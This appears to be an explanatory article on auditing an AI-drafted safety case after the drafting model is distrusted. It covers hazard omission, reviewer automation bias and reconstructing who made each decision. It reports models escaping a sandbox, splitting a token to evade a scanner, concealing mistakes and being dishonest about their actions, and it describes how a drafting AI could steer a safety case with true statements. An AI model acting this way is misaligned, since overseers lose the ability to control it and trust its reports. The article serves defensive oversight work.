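# Revalidating a safety case when a distrusted AI chose its hazards and arguments

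## Safety cases and the decisions an AI makes when it drafts one

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and car makers, hospitals and people responsible for high-rise buildings have since adopted it. The paper quotes a definition that requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for a given application in a given operating environment. Developers update the safety case from the start of design until they retire the system. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" when developers write the case only to confirm a decision already made.

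AI companies have begun to write safety cases too, and researchers are trying out language models to draft them. If a company relies on a safety case and stops trusting a model that helped write it, someone has to decide whether the case still holds. Checking each statement is not enough, because the model may have influenced which hazards the case considers.

### From system model to defeaters

A safety case starts from a system model, which describes the system, its boundary, its controls and its surroundings. Analysts use the model to search for hazards, which are states or events of the system that can lead to harm. Hazard analysis is the systematic search for hazards and their causes, and its first part, hazard identification, is listing the hazards.

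Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, put hazard analysis third in a simplified sequence of eight steps for systems such as autopilots. Engineers first describe the environment and state what the system must do. After the hazard analysis, they write safety requirements, check that these deal with every hazard, specify how the system will work, build and verify it, and finally make the overall case. They return to earlier steps when a safeguard introduces a new hazard. For example, a fire-suppression system added to address one hazard can itself fail.

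The two authors count hazard analysis among the most difficult and failure-prone of the eight steps. They know of no modern aircraft accident caused by a failure of verification, the step in which engineers check the finished system against its requirements. They trace the failures to the check on the requirements themselves, and sometimes to earlier steps, such as the hazard analysis or the description of the environment. This is their interpretation of one industry's record, but if it is right, the failures come from decisions about what to guard against, and an AI drafting a safety case can influence those decisions.

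*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, and an argument is the rule that links the two. Claims can be divided into sub-claims. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a published template whose top claim is that deploying the AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Its two sub-claims are that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks and that it poses no risk of novel ones.

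That division works only if conventional and novel attacks together cover everything that matters. Bloomfield and Rushby call a statement of this condition a side-claim. In their method, Assurance 2.0, the sub-claims must together entail the claim above them; otherwise, the reasoning has a gap.

The last element is the defeater, a stated reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Before the case is finished, its authors must refute each defeater or accept it openly as a remaining risk.

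### A coding agent with 24 listed hazards

In an invented example, a company runs an internal coding agent, an AI system that can write to the company's repositories and start training jobs on its computing cluster. The company uses three controls. A merge gate stops code from entering production repositories until a person approves it, a quota limits the size of training jobs, and a monitor (a second AI model) watches what the agent does.

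The agent's safety case lists 24 hazards. A separate language model drafted the list, two safety engineers edited the text and ran the tests, and a manager approved the case. Some months later, the company found that the drafting model had concealed actions in unrelated work and stopped using it. The company still relies on the case to run the agent, but nobody kept a clear record of who chose the boundary, the severity ratings or the defeaters.

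A small piece of the argument reads as follows.

| Element | Entry in the case |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The coding agent is acceptably safe for internal use on the company's repositories and training cluster. |
| Argument step | The argument takes the 24 listed hazards one at a time. |
| Side-claim | The 24 hazards come from a systematic analysis of the system model. |
| Claim 9 | The merge gate blocks production code that no person has approved. |
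| Evidence for claim 9 | In a test the agent attempted 400 unapproved merges, and the gate blocked all 400. |
| Defeater to claim 9 | The gate might fail under heavy load. Answer: it held at ten times the normal load. |
| Claim 17 | The agent cannot start a training job above its quota. |
| Evidence for claim 17 | The cluster rejected all 60 oversized jobs that the agent submitted in a test. |

Now suppose the list omits one hazard, which is that the agent could weaken the monitor by editing its training code and then starting the job that retrains it. The training code is in a research repository that the merge gate does not cover, and the job is small enough to fit within the quota. Claims 9 and 17 remain true, and the top claim can be false even if every line below it is true.

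The wording of the side-claim makes this possible. The argument holds only if the 24 hazards are all the hazards that matter, and they are not. The side-claim is a weaker, true statement about where the list came from, and a reader in a hurry will mistake it for a statement that the list is complete.

### False evidence and missing hazards

The distrusted model could have damaged this piece of argument in two ways, and they call for different work.

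Suppose first that the engineers chose claim 9 and left the model to run the merge test and report the result. The gate blocked 380 of the 400 attempts, but the model reported that it blocked all 400. This is an evidence-level compromise, meaning that the distrusted AI supplied or handled evidence for claims that others chose. An assessor can see from the case which claim the result supports and how the test worked, and can rerun the test without the model.

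Repeating a test has limits, particularly when the system being tested is an AI model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes replaying situations in which a model had misbehaved, and warns that the model would not necessarily take the same action again, because of randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the setting. An assessor may therefore need many runs, but still knows what to test because the claim is written in the safety case.

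An argument-level compromise occurs when the distrusted AI has influenced which hazards, claims or defeaters the safety case considers. The missing hazard of the retrained monitor is an example if the AI influenced its omission. Because nobody listed the hazard, nobody wrote a claim about it or gathered evidence for that claim. There is therefore no test of it to repeat, and an assessor could rerun every test in the file and get the same results without finding the hazard.

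Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of a cyber-misuse case with seven components, all of which had to hold, and treated them as independent. To reach 95% confidence in the whole, they needed about 99.3% in each, since 0.993 to the seventh power is roughly 0.95. By the same calculation, 24 hazard claims would each need about 99.8%.

Even if the company's assessors became certain of all 24, the top claim would still depend on the list being complete. If they give completeness a probability *q*, the argument cannot support the top claim with more confidence than *q*, because a set of statements, independent or not, is never more likely to be true together than its least likely member. Repeating tests does not raise *q*. If the assessors' best reason for believing the list complete is that a model they now distrust drew it up, *q* may be quite low, and the excellent test results will hide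 this from anyone who looks only at the claims in the file.

The problem falls between the two kinds if people chose claim 9 but the model chose which tests to run. The model could then have picked a test that the gate was bound to pass. This is closer to an evidence-level problem, because the assessor still has a claim to start from and can ask what other evidence would bear on it.

### Steering a case with true statements

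Omitting a hazard is one of several ways an AI can shape a safety case without writing anything false. The table lists seven, each with a possible example from the coding agent's case. The company does not yet know which of them, if any, its case contains.

| What the drafter does | Entry in the case | What the entry leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Draws a narrow system boundary | The system consists of the agent, the repositories, the controls and the cluster. | The people who approve merges, some of whom approve hundreds a day unread |
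| Leaves out a hazard | The case analyses 24 hazards, all of them real. | The agent retrains its own monitor |
| Merges a severe hazard into a mild one | Hazard 11: the agent alters or deletes files. Backups can restore them. | Altered security logs, which nobody would know to restore |
| Lowers a severity | Hazard 14: the agent leaks an access key. Moderate, judged by a typical key. | The few keys that open the customer database |
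| Picks a convenient acceptance criterion | At most 1 merge in 1,000 introduces a security flaw. | At 5,000 merges a month, that allows five flaws a month |
| Omits a branch when dividing a claim | The claim about training jobs divides into cost and access to data. | What a job produces, which is a changed model |
| Raises a weak defeater in place of a strong one | The merge gate might fail under heavy load. It did not. | The agent can write to the repository that holds the gate's settings |

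The boundary comes first because it affects everything after it. Analysts who leave the approvers out of the system model will not look for hazards caused by tired approvers. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, observe that large system failures often result from a boundary that includes the mechanism and its direct users but leaves out the organisation around them. They cite work by Jatho and colleagues, who applied System Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard-analysis method designed with a wider scope, to two machine-learning systems, one that monitored drug prescriptions and one that recognised faces for criminal justice. In both, the analysis revealed social and organisational hazards that had gone unrecognised.

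A drafter can also have honest reasons to draw a boundary tightly. Long (2026) explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that a boundary that is too large makes designers answer for risks they cannot control, while one that is too small permanently leaves some risks out of the argument. A drafter that wanted to leave out the approvers could therefore give a respectable reason.

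Lowering a hazard's severity rating can also reduce the work done to check it. Barrett and colleagues note that a safety case requires more confidence when the system is more critical, and that lower risks can justify less assurance work. If the company applies the same rule to each hazard, lowering hazard 14 to "moderate" means it gets fewer tests and less of the reviewers' time. Merging a severe hazard with a mild one has much the same effect, because the severe hazard then gets the control that suited the mild one.

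The acceptance criterion is a different kind of decision, because engineering cannot show that five security flaws a month are tolerable. Bloomfield and Rushby treat the tolerability of risk as a social and political matter that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. In Britain, a public inquiry into nuclear safety helped shape how the safety regulator makes such judgements. A model that writes "at most 1 in 1,000" into a draft has made such a judgement, but the figure will look like a technical parameter to the next reader.

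The weak defeater may be the hardest of the seven to notice, since it looks like diligence. Assurance 2.0 lets authors keep refuted defeaters in the file, partly so that later evaluators can see that someone has already considered their doubts. This is sensible when people raised the doubts in good faith. In the coding agent's case, an assessor who wonders about the merge gate will find a doubt about it, with a load test to answer it, and may well move on. The same two authors name complacency and confirmation bias as the primary hazards of assurance work.

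None of the seven requires an AI or an intention. Engineers often draw boundaries too tightly and forget hazards. A missing hazard or defeater is an ordinary omission if it was left out through lack of knowledge, time or care, and a steered omission if the drafting AI acted to keep it out. The two can look identical on the page. Ordinary omissions are also easy to make when the system being assessed is an AI. Lee and colleagues point out that classical cases assume well-understood behaviour and hazards that analysts can list systematically, whereas developers discover many capabilities of a modern model only after training it.

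### AI drafters in 2026 and the loss of trust

Researchers have tried language models at nearly every stage of this work. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026), which proposes a language-model framework for medical-device documents, cites earlier studies of models in hazard analysis (including "Can large language models assist in hazard analysis?"), in failure mode and effects analysis (which examines the ways each part can fail), and in writing a safety case for Baidu's Apollo self-driving system. How well the models do these tasks is still in dispute.

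Other work covers the later stages. *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) covers grading the doubts that models raise, and *LLMs as Judges* (2025) covers using models to review finished cases. Barrett and colleagues had a panel of language models estimate the probabilities in their argument. Lee and colleagues propose a case-building tool that structures the claims around an imported risk assessment, so a hazard missing from the assessment would have no claim unless someone added it later.

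Demand for safety cases is growing. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI wrote that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run, though it called full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November OpenAI required every research workload in which a model acts as an agent to have a link to an approved safety case. A company with a rule like that has many safety cases to write, and having a model write the first drafts is an obvious way to save time.

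A company may stop trusting a model because of conduct unrelated to safety cases. In July 2026, OpenAI described how a model it had trained for very long tasks did things during limited internal use that its evaluations had not caught. In one session, the model was told to post its results only to Slack, but it spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to contain it, and then opened a public request on GitHub. In another, a scanner blocked it from using an authentication token, so it split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them when the program ran. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and a monitor that follows whole sessions, then restored limited use.

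OpenAI said of the second session that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. A hazard list has the same weakness, because a reviewer can accept each of the 24 entries and still approve a list that is missing a hazard.

Other reports describe conduct that would discredit a drafter more directly. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* relays an Axios account of models that, during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to conceal mistakes, made up missing historical data and hid mismatches between versions of source material. Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was not always honest with users about which actions it had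 taken. If a model like that had drafted a hazard list, reviewers could place little trust in its account of how it chose the hazards.

All of this concerns coding, research and data work. It gives a company good reason to re-examine anything important that such a model drafted, but it does not show that the model steered a safety case. There appears to be no published instance of a safety case being withdrawn because its AI author had steered it. The nearest warnings are about carelessness, such as Tobin's (2026) caution to workplace-safety teams, in *When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?*, that unreviewed AI-written policies can create serious compliance risks. The lack of a known instance is only weak reassurance, because a steered safety case need not contain a false statement, and a company that found a steered case in its internal files might not publish it.

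## Why reviewers of an existing hazard list miss what is absent

The cheapest check available to the company with the coding agent is to show its 24 hazards to a few experienced engineers and ask them what is missing. Psychologists have studied similar tasks since the 1970s, and their results suggest that the engineers would notice some gaps but still think the list more complete than it is. The experiments used faulty cars and breast X-rays, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how large it would be for a safety case.

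### The car that will not start

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how people judge a tree for a car that fails to start. The full tree had seven main branches. Six named a type of cause, such as the battery, the ignition system or vandalism, and the seventh was "all other problems".

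One group of experienced mechanics saw the full tree. Each imagined 100 cases in which a car would not start and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches. Cases from the missing branches now belonged under "all other problems", but this group raised its estimate for that category by only about half as much as it should have.

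Suppose, to use invented numbers, that mechanics with the full tree assign 40 cases to the three branches that the short tree omits and 5 to "all other problems". Mechanics with the short tree should then assign 45 cases to "all other problems". If they raise it by half the required amount, it holds 25, and the other 20 cases go to the remaining branches. The short tree therefore hides some causes and makes the remaining ones look more common than they are.

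Experienced mechanics know the usual reasons why a car will not start, so lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for their failure to notice omissions. People who were not mechanics did much worse, but Fischhoff and colleagues found that students and mechanics were both insensitive to omissions. The mechanics also had the words "all other problems" in front of them, a reminder that most reviewers of a hazard list do not get and that the coding agent's safety case does not include.

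Later researchers disagreed about the cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations:

- Availability: people judge a cause by how easily it comes to mind, and a printed cause comes to mind more easily than an absent one.
- Ambiguity: people remember the missing cause but count it under one of the remaining branches.
- Credibility: people assume that whoever drew the tree would not have left out anything important.

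To separate these, the two researchers varied how credible the story behind the tree was and watched people come up with their own causes and sort causes into categories. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to such estimates, and that any ambiguity the tree's designer could not remove added to that threat. They attributed none of the underestimate to credibility, although their subjects had clear ideas about what makes a tree credible.

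The result on credibility matters because the company might hope to solve its problem by warning reviewers that a distrusted AI drafted the list and that they should assume nothing about its completeness. If people overlook a missing cause mainly because it does not come to mind, the warning will make them more suspicious without making the hazard easier to think of. News that the drafter concealed its actions is a stronger signal than a laboratory cover story, so a real warning might do more than the experiment suggests, but the reviewers would still be looking at the same 24 entries.

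Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, proposed that the effect arises because people begin by giving every listed possibility an equal share of the probability, then adjust too little for what they know. They argued that availability, ambiguity and the wish to please the experimenter cannot fully explain it. In five studies, people's estimates depended on how the researchers divided the possibilities. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

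With the coding agent, this habit would lead reviewers to underweight the missing hazards. A reviewer who starts with equal shares for 24 listed hazards and "anything else" gives everything outside the list one part in 25, or 4%, before making any adjustment. The habit would also benefit a drafter that merged two hazards. If altered security logs share a line with deleted files, the two together start with one share instead of the two they should have.

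Ofir, in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject judged a shortened tree more accurately but still did not adjust completely for the missing branches.

In *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, a review of psychological research for safety engineers, Strigini (1996) offers a reason why reviewers miss omissions. Experts are good at picking up cues, so they are fairly reliable at finding visible errors, such as a wrong type of gate in a fault tree, but an omission leaves fewer cues. Strigini suggests that an engineer who judges a tree complete is probably comparing it with complete and incomplete trees seen before, and remembering what people typically leave out.

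Reviewers build that kind of memory by seeing many similar cases and learning afterwards which lists had gaps. Coding agents are new, and a reviewer who approves an incomplete list may not find out for years. An engineer with 20 years in aviation will know the usual omissions in an aircraft analysis but may have no experience with an agent that can retrain its own monitor.

### Film readers and computer prompts

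The fault-tree experiments measured estimates, but the company's reviewers would have to search for missing hazards. Breast screening is a closer comparison. Film readers examine X-rays for signs of cancer, some with software that marks suspicious areas. When the software misses a cancer, the reader is in roughly the position of a reviewer whose list lacks a hazard. Researchers can also use biopsies and later screening to learn whether a patient had cancer, but nobody can check a hazard list that way.

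Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, gave 20 film readers 60 cases, including 30 cancers, with prompts from computer-aided detection (CAD) software. The researchers had picked the cases so that the software missed 20 of the 30 cancers, marking the wrong area in 11 and nothing in 9. They did not tell the readers this, and the readers knew the software from an earlier trial in which it had missed about a third of the cancers.

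The readers sent only 52% of the cancers for further tests. The researchers wondered whether the figure was so low because the cases were too hard, so they showed the same 60 to 19 other readers without prompts. Those readers caught 68%. The table groups the cancers by how the software had handled them.

| Cancers | Caught by readers with prompts | Caught by readers without prompts |
|---|---|---|
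| All 30 | 52% | 68% |
| 10 that the software marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 that it marked in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| 9 that it did not mark | 21% | 46% |

The readers with prompts caught fewer than half as many of the unmarked cancers as the readers without prompts. Six experienced readers later re-examined the 30 cancers, and the researchers used their judgements to identify six cancers that were probably impossible to see. Without those six cancers, the overall figures were 61% with prompts and 73% without, and the figures for unmarked cancers were 33% and 54%.

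Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers to the two groups at random because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. The groups may therefore have differed in skill. However, the difference in qualifications would be expected to produce the opposite result, since 12 of the 20 readers with prompts were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without.

The readers with prompts were also a little less likely to send people for tests. They caught fewer of the correctly marked cancers and raised fewer false alarms, though neither difference was statistically significant. A general reluctance to order tests could explain some of the gap for unmarked cancers, but probably not all of it, because that gap was 25 percentage points, compared with 9 for correctly marked cancers.

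Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a missing prompt might mislead a reader. The reader may relax and stop searching too early, or may notice something odd but decide it is harmless because the software has not marked it. Both could happen to someone reviewing a hazard list. One reviewer might never think of the retrained monitor. Another might think of it but drop it, assuming that a serious hazard would already be on the list.

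Psychologists use the term automation bias for this tendency to rely on automated output at the expense of one's own search and judgement. Such reliance can be reasonable, because the software in the study marked so many harmless areas that a case with no marks was more likely to be normal. Reviewers have similar reason to trust a model that usually drafts good hazard lists, but their trust does the most harm when the model leaves something out.

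Average results can hide the harm. The earlier trial had 50 readers and 180 cases, and the prompts made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers caught overall. But the software had missed only about 16 of the cancers in the trial, too few for the analysis Alberdi and colleagues wanted. A company that compared the average quality of AI-drafted and human hazard lists could be reassured in the same way.

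Some readers did not notice that the software had become much worse. Only 10 of the 20 returned a questionnaire afterwards. Four of those 10 thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five found its prompts more useful than in the earlier trial.

### Searching before seeing the prompts

The researchers had told readers to look at the films in the normal way before turning to the prompts, but this instruction evidently gave limited protection. Each reader made one decision, after seeing both the films and the prompts, so readers could turn to the prompts before they had finished searching the films.

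*The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) tested a stricter order, in which participants searched a mammogram and gave an answer before they saw the computer's prompts, then answered again. Twenty people with no training in reading mammograms each viewed 1,000 images this way and, in a separate session, 1,000 with the prompts shown from the start. Cancer was present in 10% of the images.

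Participants missed 21% of the cancers when they answered before the prompts appeared, and 29% when the prompts appeared immediately. False alarms did not differ significantly. The improvement came from cancers for which the software had marked the wrong place, which suggests that searching first protects people from being misled by misplaced prompts.

It did not clearly help with cancers that the software left unmarked, where Kunar found no significant difference between the two orders. These unmarked cancers are the closest match to a hazard missing from a list. The experiment therefore only partly supports the common advice that people should think for themselves before looking at a machine's output.

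The speed of the task may be part of the reason. Participants averaged about 1.25 seconds on the first answer and half a second on the next. They also knew that prompts were coming. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, who found that people looked at less of an image when they expected the software to check it afterwards. A hazard analysis takes days, which leaves much more time for independent thought, but engineers who expect an existing list to fill their gaps might also cut their search short.

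But participants who searched and answered before seeing the software's prompt missed 11% of the cancers it marked correctly, compared with 6% when the prompt appeared at once. Kunar suggests that they stuck to their first answer. Engineers who have made their own hazard list may likewise be too quick to reject a good entry on someone else's, so the person who compares the lists should have to state a reason before dropping any entry.

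In another of Kunar's experiments, participants could choose whether to see the prompts after answering. They chose to see them for only 34% of images. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the prompts appeared automatically, though they raised fewer false alarms. If a company lets engineers decide whether to compare two hazard lists, many of them may skip it.

All of these searches are harder when the target is rare. Kunar reports an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find a target stop looking sooner and want more evidence before they report one. A reviewer who has read many hazard lists and rarely found a serious gap is in a similar position.

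### Siddique's model of a reviewer with an AI draft

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) combines findings of this kind into a mathematical model of hazard analysis. The title refers to how an AI draft narrows what its human reviewer then considers. The model has four mechanisms, each with a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the reviewer's ability remains under it.

| Mechanism | What happens to the reviewer | Value in Siddique's example |
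|---|---|---|
| Scope framing | The reviewer thinks in the draft's categories, and other hazards become harder to imagine. | 0.8 |
| Attention | Checking the listed entries takes most of the effort, and 30% is left for independent search. | 0.3 |
| Confidence | The reviewer doubts hazards that the AI did not list and keeps only 70% of them. | 0.7 |
| Time | Managers see a draft appear in minutes and cut the schedule by 40%. | 0.6 |

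Scope framing is a form of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a first estimate or description. Siddique multiplies the first three values to get 0.168. Multiplying that by 0.6 for the lost time gives about 0.10, so the reviewer keeps about a tenth of their ability to find hazards the AI missed.

Let *h* be the share of all hazards that a person would find working alone, *a* the share that the AI finds, *s* the combined value of the first three mechanisms, *t* the value for time and *k* the number of reviewers. The expected share of hazards on the final list is then

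a + (1 − a) × [1 − (1 − s × t × h)^k]

The first term covers hazards in the AI's draft, on the assumption that reviewers keep all of them. The rest covers hazards the AI missed. Each reviewer finds such a hazard with probability s × t × h, and the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one reviewer finds it.

In Siddique's example, a person alone finds 0.85 of the hazards and the AI finds 0.65. When one person reviews the AI's list, the share found is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85, or about 0.68, which is less than the person would have found without the AI's help.

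Siddique describes these values as illustrative, says that nobody has measured them in safety engineering, and asks for controlled studies in which engineers carry out hazard analyses under different arrangements. The value for attention matters most. Without any of the four mechanisms, the formula gives 0.95. Scope framing lowers this to 0.89, and attention then lowers it to 0.72.

The size of that drop depends on the assumption that someone with 30% of the time finds 30% of the hazards. Engineers probably find the obvious hazards first, so they would find more than 30% in that time. They would still be most likely to miss the hazards that take longest to find, which may be the ones that matter.

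The model also implies that if a reviewer adds so little, an AI draft is harmless only when the AI finds nearly as many hazards as the person it replaces. Siddique puts the threshold at 0.74 of the hazards in this example, but the paper's formula gives about 0.84. If the AI found 0.74 of the hazards, the reviewed list would contain about 0.76 of them, well below the 0.85 that the person finds alone.

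It is hard to say whether current models meet either figure. Siddique cites two studies of the quality of what models wrote. Diemert and Weber found useful information in 64% of a model's answers about hazards. Qi and colleagues tested four models on a hazard-analysis method from the process industries and found 19% to 37% of the scenarios valid. To measure the share of hazards that a model finds, researchers would need a complete list to compare its answers with, and Siddique argues that nobody can confirm that a list is complete before a system is in use.

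### Four ways to combine people and an AI

Siddique uses the term "serial dependency" for the usual arrangement, in which an AI drafts and people review, and compares it with three others. In independent analysis, people and the AI make separate lists, and a lead analyst merges them. In tool augmentation, people find all the hazards while the AI handles formatting and cross-references to standards. In human-initiated exploration, a person makes a list first and then asks the AI what is missing.

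The published comparison favours independent analysis more than it should, because it gives that arrangement three people and serial dependency only one. The third column below uses one person for each. The last column, which is not in the paper, applies the paper's formulas to hazards that the AI withholds entirely, so that only the person can find them.

| Arrangement | Share of hazards found in Siddique's example | With one person | Withheld hazards found by one person |
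|---|---|---|---|
| Serial dependency | 0.68 (one person) | 0.68 | 9% |
| Independent analysis | 0.88 (three people) | 0.84 | 78% |
| Tool augmentation | 0.84 (one person) | 0.84 | 84% |
| Human-initiated exploration | 0.90 (one person) | 0.90 | 85% |

Serial dependency rises to 0.73 and independent analysis stays at 0.88 when each has three people. The 15-point gap is smaller than the published 20 points but still large.

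For independent analysis with one person, the example gives 0.84, which is lower than the 0.85 that the person finds alone, even though adding a second list cannot remove hazards from the first. The result is lower because the formula for this arrangement sets aside 12% of hazards as blind spots that people and AI share. With that allowance, a person working alone would find only about 78%. The example therefore uses two different baselines, and the difference between 78% and 85% in the last column means little.

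Time matters more. The example cuts the serial reviewer's time by 40% but leaves the others' unchanged. Siddique says time pressure also affects the first stage of human-initiated exploration, but the formula for that arrangement omits it. With the same 40% cut, the person finds 0.51 of the hazards before turning to the AI, and the final share falls from 0.90 to about 0.67, slightly worse than serial dependency. A company that asks its engineers to search first but gives them too little time could lose the whole benefit on ordinary hazards.

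The order of work makes a large difference to how many withheld hazards are found, even with less time. The serial reviewer finds about 9% of them (0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85), and the person who searches first finds 51%. This difference does not show in the overall score of 0.68 because most of the hazards it covers are ones the AI listed. The same 9% applies to any hazard absent from the draft, whether the AI withheld it or did not know about it.

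The two engineers in the coding agent's case edited a list that the model had drafted. If each independently had a 9% chance of adding the retrained monitor, the chance that at least one would add it was about 17%. The true chance would be lower if they overlooked many of the same things, which is likely because they worked from the same draft.

The breast-screening results suggest that Siddique's values may be too pessimistic. Readers with prompts caught 21% of the unmarked cancers, a little under half the 46% that readers without prompts caught. If a hazard reviewer's detection rate fell by the same proportion from an unaided 85%, the reviewer would find about 39% of the hazards missing from the draft, more than four times Siddique's figure.

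Hazard reviewers will probably do worse than film readers, however, because a film reader has the whole image to look at, including the part that contains the unmarked cancer. None of the 24 entries describes the agent editing its monitor's training code, so a reviewer has to work out that sequence from knowledge of the system. On either figure, if the company relies on one person reading the list, it is more likely than not to miss a given hazard.

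Reviewers will do better if they have already searched for hazards themselves, so the company needs to know how its engineers worked as well as what they approved. Siddique recommends that assessors ask three questions, the first being which arrangement governed each part of the analysis. For the coding agent, the answer depends on whether either engineer wrote down any hazards before opening the model's draft.

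## Reconstructing which decisions the AI made

An assessor cannot tell from the finished safety case how the engineers worked. Siddique points out that two hazard tables can look identical even when people reasoned out one and used an AI only to format it, while an AI wrote the other and people accepted it. To tell them apart, the assessor has to go back to the drafts, messages and logs behind the case.

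No procedure for such an audit appears to have been published, but the steps are fairly simple. The assessor lists the decisions that shaped the safety case. For each one, the assessor collects the dated records, finds the first relevant AI output, and grades the decision by what people had done before that output.

### Decisions and the records behind them

The table puts the decisions in order of reach, starting with those that limit the most later work.

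| Decision | What it controls | Records of who decided |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary and model | Where analysts look for hazards | Oldest diagrams, design notes, the prompt that described the system |
| Losses that count | Which events qualify as hazards | Management memos, workshop notes, prompts |
| Hazard list | Which claims anyone writes | Dated drafts, private notes, workshop notes, session logs |
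| Severity ranking | How much testing each hazard gets | Spreadsheet history, minutes, comments |
| Decomposition into claims | Which branches need evidence | Outlines, tracked changes, prompts |
| Acceptance criteria | What counts as a pass | Risk policy, approval emails, tickets |
| Choice of tests | What the evidence can reveal | Test plans, code history, tickets |
| Defeaters raised and closed | Which doubts look settled | Review comments, tickets, the AI's summaries |

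Losses are the outcomes the company wants to prevent, such as a leak of customer data. If nobody counts an outcome as a loss, analysts have no reason to list the events that lead to it.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a hazard-analysis tool that shows why the early decisions matter most. A language model first writes the losses, the hazards and a description of which parts of the system control which others. For every control action in that description, the software then creates a slot for each of four ways the action could be unsafe. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply. The researchers call this "completeness by construction", but the analysis is complete only relative to the description the model wrote. If the model left out the job that retrains the coding agent's monitor, the software would create no slots for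 that job.

Prompts are especially useful records because they show what people had decided before the model answered. If an engineer wrote, "List hazards for an agent that uses these repositories, this cluster and these human approvers," the engineer had already set the system's boundary. A prompt such as "Read the repositories, describe the system and list its hazards" left that decision to the model.

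The assessor should also interview the engineers separately, before they reread the file. After months of working with the model's categories, they may sincerely remember some as their own.

### Records that the AI wrote or could edit

The company distrusts the drafting AI because it concealed actions, so the AI's account of who decided what is weak evidence. A line such as "the team agreed the system boundary" in an AI-written meeting summary may be accurate, but the assessor needs another reason to believe it. Human notes are also weaker evidence if the AI had permission to edit them. Models at OpenAI hid mismatches between versions of source material, and similar behaviour here would make a comparison of drafts unreliable.

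The assessor needs to know which systems the AI could write to at the time, and should work from copies the AI could not have altered, such as backups, the mail server or photographs of a whiteboard. The AI's summaries can still provide leads, such as the date of a meeting whose attendees kept their own notes.

Logs can help reconstruct the AI's decisions if the company kept the right ones. Tetteh and colleagues warn that AI analysis tools without explicit safeguards keep no record linking a prompt to the text it produced. Their own tool logs the time, model and analysis step of every call, and each run has a manifest identifying the versions of the software, system description and instructions.

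By default, however, the log stores only a hash of each prompt and response, to limit how much sensitive text it holds. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. An assessor can check a saved prompt against its hash, but nobody can recover a lost prompt from the hash. For this audit the company would need the full text, which the tool saves only if the user asks for it.

If no record shows who made a decision, the assessor should treat it as the AI's. Siddique describes AI drafting followed by human review as the dominant arrangement in practice, so AI influence is a reasonable starting guess. Wrongly attributing a decision to the AI is also the less serious mistake, because it leads to some unnecessary rework, whereas the opposite mistake can leave in place a decision the AI steered. And if missing records counted in the case's favour, deleting a record would improve the case's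 grade.

Companies lose records for innocent reasons, so this rule will sometimes lead the assessor to discount good work. But the rule only governs how far the assessor relies on a decision, and a missing record is not evidence that the AI steered it. The rule does not apply where the AI could not have been involved, such as to a boundary that the company fixed before it had access to the model.

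### Grading each decision

Each decision gets one of four grades.

| Grade | What happened | Record needed |
|---|---|---|
| People first | People decided before any AI output on the matter. | A dated record older than that output |
| Parallel | People and the AI decided separately, without contact. | Both versions, and access logs or similar proof of separation |
| Reviewed draft | The AI drafted and people reviewed. | The draft and evidence of the review |
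| AI alone | The AI decided and nobody reviewed the decision. | None, since this is also the grade when no record survives |

Having people review the AI's draft does not make the hazard list independent of the AI, because reviewers tend to miss hazards that are absent from the list. Their approval is evidence about the entries they read. A check is independent only if a person's chance of finding a hazard does not depend on whether the AI listed it.

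A heavily edited draft may still contain only the hazards that the AI chose. Siddique cites work by Charalampidou and colleagues in which about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote needed expert correction. Reviewers could make that many corrections without adding a hazard. The assessor should therefore count the entries that people added and check when they added them.

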